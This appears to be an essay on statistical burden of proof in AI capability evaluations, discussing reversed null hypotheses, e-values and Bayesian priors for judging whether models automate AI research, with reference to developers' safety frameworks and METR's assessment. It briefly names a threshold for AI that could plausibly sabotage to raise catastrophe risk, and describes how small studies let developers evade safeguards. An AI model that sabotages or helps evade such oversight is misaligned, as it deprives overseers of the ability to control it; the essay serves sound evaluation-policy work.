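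An inconclusive study can be reported as finding no proof that the model matches experts, or as failing to rule out that it does. A developer that wants to avoid safeguards will prefer the first description, and if that is enough to avoid them, it also has a reason to keep the study small. Reversing the null hypothesis, so that the developer must show that the model falls short of experts, removes this incentive because a study too small to show this leaves the safeguards in place.

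Rule-out claims need a lot of evidence, though. If experts solve 14 of 20 tasks, the upper limit falls below −20 percentage points only if the AI solves no more than four of its 20. Such a study would have only about a 28% chance of ruling out an AI with a true success rate of 30%, against 70% for the experts. An 80% chance would take about 83 tasks on each side, or about 350 if the AI's true rate were 40%. With five tasks, no result would be enough even if the experts' 70% were known exactly, because an AI that truly solved half of such tasks would fail all five 3.1% of the time, which is above the 2.5% limit.

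### The precedent of damaged land

Environmental scientists faced the same problem when they compared mined or polluted land with undisturbed land nearby. With the ordinary test for a difference, a landowner who takes few samples will probably find no significant difference. McDonald and Erickson (1994), in *Testing for Bioequivalence in Field Studies*, proposed borrowing the test used for generic drugs. Under that test, a site counts as damaged until the data show it is close enough to a clean one.

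Suppose plants cover 50% of the undisturbed land, and a restored site must have at least 40%. A survey of the site estimates 44%, with an interval from 36% to 52%. The ordinary test finds no significant difference from 50%, so the owner could stop work. Under the reversed burden, the lower limit of 36% falls below the required 40%, so the owner has to take more samples or continue the restoration.

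Like the landowner, an AI developer that wants to stop taking precautions would have to supply the evidence, but it would have to prove a gap between its AI and expert researchers rather than a similarity.

Critics of reversed burdens object that small samples can almost never meet them. If a developer can afford only five expert attempts, the model will be treated as expert-level whatever the results, even if everyone considers it hopeless. The rule is then a standing presumption rather than a test, and if the safeguards are expensive, a developer could reasonably object that it effectively bans cheap studies.

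This objection is stronger for AI than for land, because soil samples cost less than expert researchers. Using easier tasks is one way to meet it. An AI that usually fails at tasks experts finish in an hour is unlikely to replace them on projects that take weeks. At $150 an hour, 83 one-hour attempts would cost about $12,000. The inference isn't certain, since AI systems sometimes fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones.

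It also stops working once models pass the easy tasks. If an AI scores near the maximum on such tasks, no number of them can rule out that it has reached the threshold. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident that AI was not yet doubling the company's research speed, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements in the models.

A standing presumption that a model has the capability can still be good policy when safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm of missing it. In that case, the developer should adopt the presumption openly and not run tests too small to change the decision.

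### What the developers' thresholds say about doubt

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026), the company will consider its threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that either of two conditions holds. One is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating AI research.

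The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect. That rate must also be double the fastest Anthropic has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, and it must be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

"If we determine" implies the null hypothesis that the models have not crossed the threshold, so an inconclusive result is treated as not crossing it. The wording about causes reverses the burden of proof, because once progress has doubled, Anthropic would have to show that automation is not a plausible explanation. "Observe or expect" is harder to classify because it sets no standard of proof.

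Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic reverses the burden of proof. Its threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that could plausibly make a later catastrophe more likely through sabotage. A developer would have to rule out that possibility to stay below it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research agent or developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. These definitions don't specify who must prove what, but requiring the speed-up to last for months suggests a null hypothesis that the level has not been reached.

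Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one level for AI that has already been used to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It has another for AI that can fully automate, at a comparable cost, the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. Both definitions imply the same null hypothesis as OpenAI's. Google DeepMind partly compensates for this with early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches the level.

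None of these definitions includes a margin, an error rate or a rule for inconclusive results. They also measure different things. A company's progress could double while its AI still falls well short of its researchers, so a model that fails a parity test could still meet Anthropic's second condition. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking, in its February risk report, the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

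The February report also shows how easily the burden of proof can shift unnoticed. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, and counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence inadequate to establish this, partly because the survey was so small. METR based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is informative only to the extent that such automation would have become public.

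### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed public example of judging whether a developer was near such a threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, but didn't try the unreleased models themselves.

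The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic's threshold, a ratio of 2, can replace −Δ. An interval entirely above 2 would show that progress had doubled, and one entirely below 2 would rule out a doubling. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it does neither.

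The true uncertainty is larger than the interval because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The comparison period also doesn't exactly match the one in Anthropic's policy. If progress was unusually slow before October 2025, the later increase looks larger than it should.

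METR's staff combined the benchmark data with interviews and confidential measurements, without applying a formal test. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. That guess easily meets the policy's "plausible" standard, but the doubling remains uncertain.

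In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it concerns researchers' productivity, not the progress of models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how much the two can differ. Part of the progress comes from growth in computing power, so doubling the overall rate of progress requires research to produce improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to research, and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra guesses that a doubling currently requires a speed-up of about ten times, because improvements get harder to find. The polls are therefore compatible with a doubling, but they are weak evidence for it.

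The same evidence led to several different public statements. Anthropic's public risk report of August stated that AI had significantly sped up the company's research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of a speed-up just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met that threshold.

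Much of this disagreement is about the burden of proof. Anthropic's August statement was defensible if the null hypothesis is that progress has not doubled. But if the null hypothesis is that progress has doubled, an estimate just below 2 with this much uncertainty does not come close to ruling it out. Outsiders could not settle the matter from the data because Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, and according to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

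### A default set in advance

The simplest way to handle an inconclusive result is to decide beforehand what it will trigger. Anthropic did this under an earlier version of its policy, which had a threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level research. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 without having to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold.

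A default can include some safeguards and leave out others. A developer could require less demanding measures, such as closer monitoring of its own AI agents, after any inconclusive result and keep the most demanding ones for models that have clearly reached the capability level. Anthropic's policy mentions the possibility of earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

Defaults help only if developers follow them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that a company whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless will change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even then. Making an exception after seeing the result has the same weakness as choosing a margin at that point.

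### Testing until the answer is clear

A developer could also add tasks until the interval lies entirely on one side of −Δ, but repeated checks increase the chance of error. Suppose an AI is exactly at the margin and the developer checks after each of five equal batches, using the usual multiplier of 1.96. The chance of wrongly ruling out the capability at some point rises from 2.5% to about 7%. Raising the multiplier to 2.41 at every check brings it back to 2.5%.

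E-values let the developer check the results after every task. If the null hypothesis is true, an e-value built up task by task has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it does.

Suppose the experts' success rate is known to be 70% and the margin is 20 points. To rule out the capability, the developer must reject success rates of 50% or more. A simple e-value compares 50% with a guess of 20%. It starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.6 (0.8/0.5) after each failure and by 0.4 (0.2/0.5) after each success. Eight failures in a row raise it to 43, which is enough. If the AI succeeds once, the developer needs ten failures. A test with a fixed number of tasks could have stopped after six straight failures, so being free to stop at any time adds two tasks here. If the AI's true rate is 20%, the study will need about 20 tasks on average.

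A second e-value can test for parity at the same time by comparing 50% with 70%. Each success multiplies it by 1.4 and each failure by 0.6, so 11 successes in a row would bring it to 40. The developer continues until one of the two e-values reaches 40 or the money runs out. If the money runs out first, the default applies.

These error rates are for a test of one model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 as newer internal models were added. A developer that tests every new model has many chances to make a mistake. If ten successive models had all just reached the level and each test had a 2.5% chance of missing it, the chance of at least one miss would be about 22%.

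### The probability that the AI has reached the level

A decision-maker may care less about error rates than about the probability that this particular AI has reached the level. Bayesian statistics gives that probability. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution for d before the study, and updates it with the data.

If the prior and the sampling error are both normally distributed, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the observed difference, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance, so the more precise source counts for more. In the example of 12 successes in 20 against 14 in 20, the observed difference is −10 points with a standard error of 15. The table shows the probability that d is above −20 for four priors, and for a study ten times as large with the same success rates.

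| Prior for d | Before the study | After 20 tasks per side | After 200 tasks per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 0, standard deviation 15 | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Flat, so that all values are equally likely | Undefined | 75% | 98% |
| Average −40, standard deviation 15 | 9% | 32% | 95% |
| Average −50, standard deviation 10 | 0.1% | 2% | 73% |

After the small study, the probability ranges from 2% to 92%, depending almost entirely on what the person believed beforehand. After the larger one, even the strongest sceptic thinks the AI has probably reached the level. A Bayesian analysis of a handful of tasks therefore mostly reflects the analyst's prior. Stating that prior openly is still useful, because other people can then challenge it. But a developer that chooses its own prior can get nearly any answer, just as it could by choosing its own margin.

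### How high a probability is too high?

The probability at which a developer should act depends on the costs of the two errors. Let q be the probability that the AI has reached the level, M the cost of missing it, and F the cost of a false alarm, meaning safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Leaving the safeguards off has an expected cost of q × M. Applying them has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F. Applying them is better if

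q × M > (1 − q) × F

which rearranges to

q > F / (F + M)

If missing a capability does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The developer should treat the level as reached once the probability that the AI has reached it passes 10%, even though at that point it probably has not. If the two errors are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50%.

Under the formula, each burden of proof also implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. With a flat prior, ruling out the capability at the 2.5% level means requiring q to be below 2.5%, which makes sense if a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. Waiting for proof of parity means acting only when q is above 97.5%, as if a false alarm were 39 times as bad as a miss. Few people who worry about automated AI research would accept that second ratio, but a developer in effect adopts it when it assumes a threshold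 hasn't been reached because nobody has shown that it has.

In the 20-task example, three of the four priors give a probability above 10%, so the people who hold them would apply the safeguards, but the strongest sceptic would not. The costs can help show whether more data is worth collecting to resolve the disagreement. If a false alarm costs $10 million, a miss costs $90 million and q is 75%, the developer should apply the safeguards, at an expected cost of 25% × $10 million, or $2.5 million. Removing all doubt would be worth up to that amount. A study with 83 expert attempts at $1,200 each would cost about $100,000, so it could be well worth running even if it left some doubt.

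The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's acceleration. If we treat METR's benchmark interval as a probability distribution with its midpoint at 1.9, the chance that the true ratio is at least 2 is roughly 40%. Treating the threshold as unmet would then be the better choice only if a miss did less than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. Giving more weight to the estimate of 1.4 for all developers would lower that probability. But METR's overall judgement of "about twice" implies a chance of around 50%, far above a 10% cut-off.

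The cost ratio is a guess, and the harm from a missed capability may be impossible to quantify. The ratio also depends on how effective the safeguards are, since a miss matters less if they would have prevented little harm. People using the formula still have to make these judgements, but they must state them before they know which decision the judgements will favour.

### The case against a verdict

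Some statisticians would rather estimate d, publish the interval and let decision-makers judge than run a test. A verdict discards information, since intervals of −21 to +40 and −60 to −19 are both inconclusive at a 20-point margin although they suggest very different things. A verdict also makes a small change look decisive. By Brinsa's account, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

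That is a good argument for always publishing the estimate and its interval, but a less convincing one against having a rule. Safeguards are either in place or not, so someone will use the interval to decide, and without a rule they can choose how to interpret it after seeing which answer suits them. The developer usually makes this decision, and it pays for the safeguards but bears only a small part of the harm from a missed capability.

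In its policy, Anthropic says that outside bodies should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Such a body could also set the margin, the prior and the default before a study begins, which would separate that role from the developer's role of supplying the evidence.
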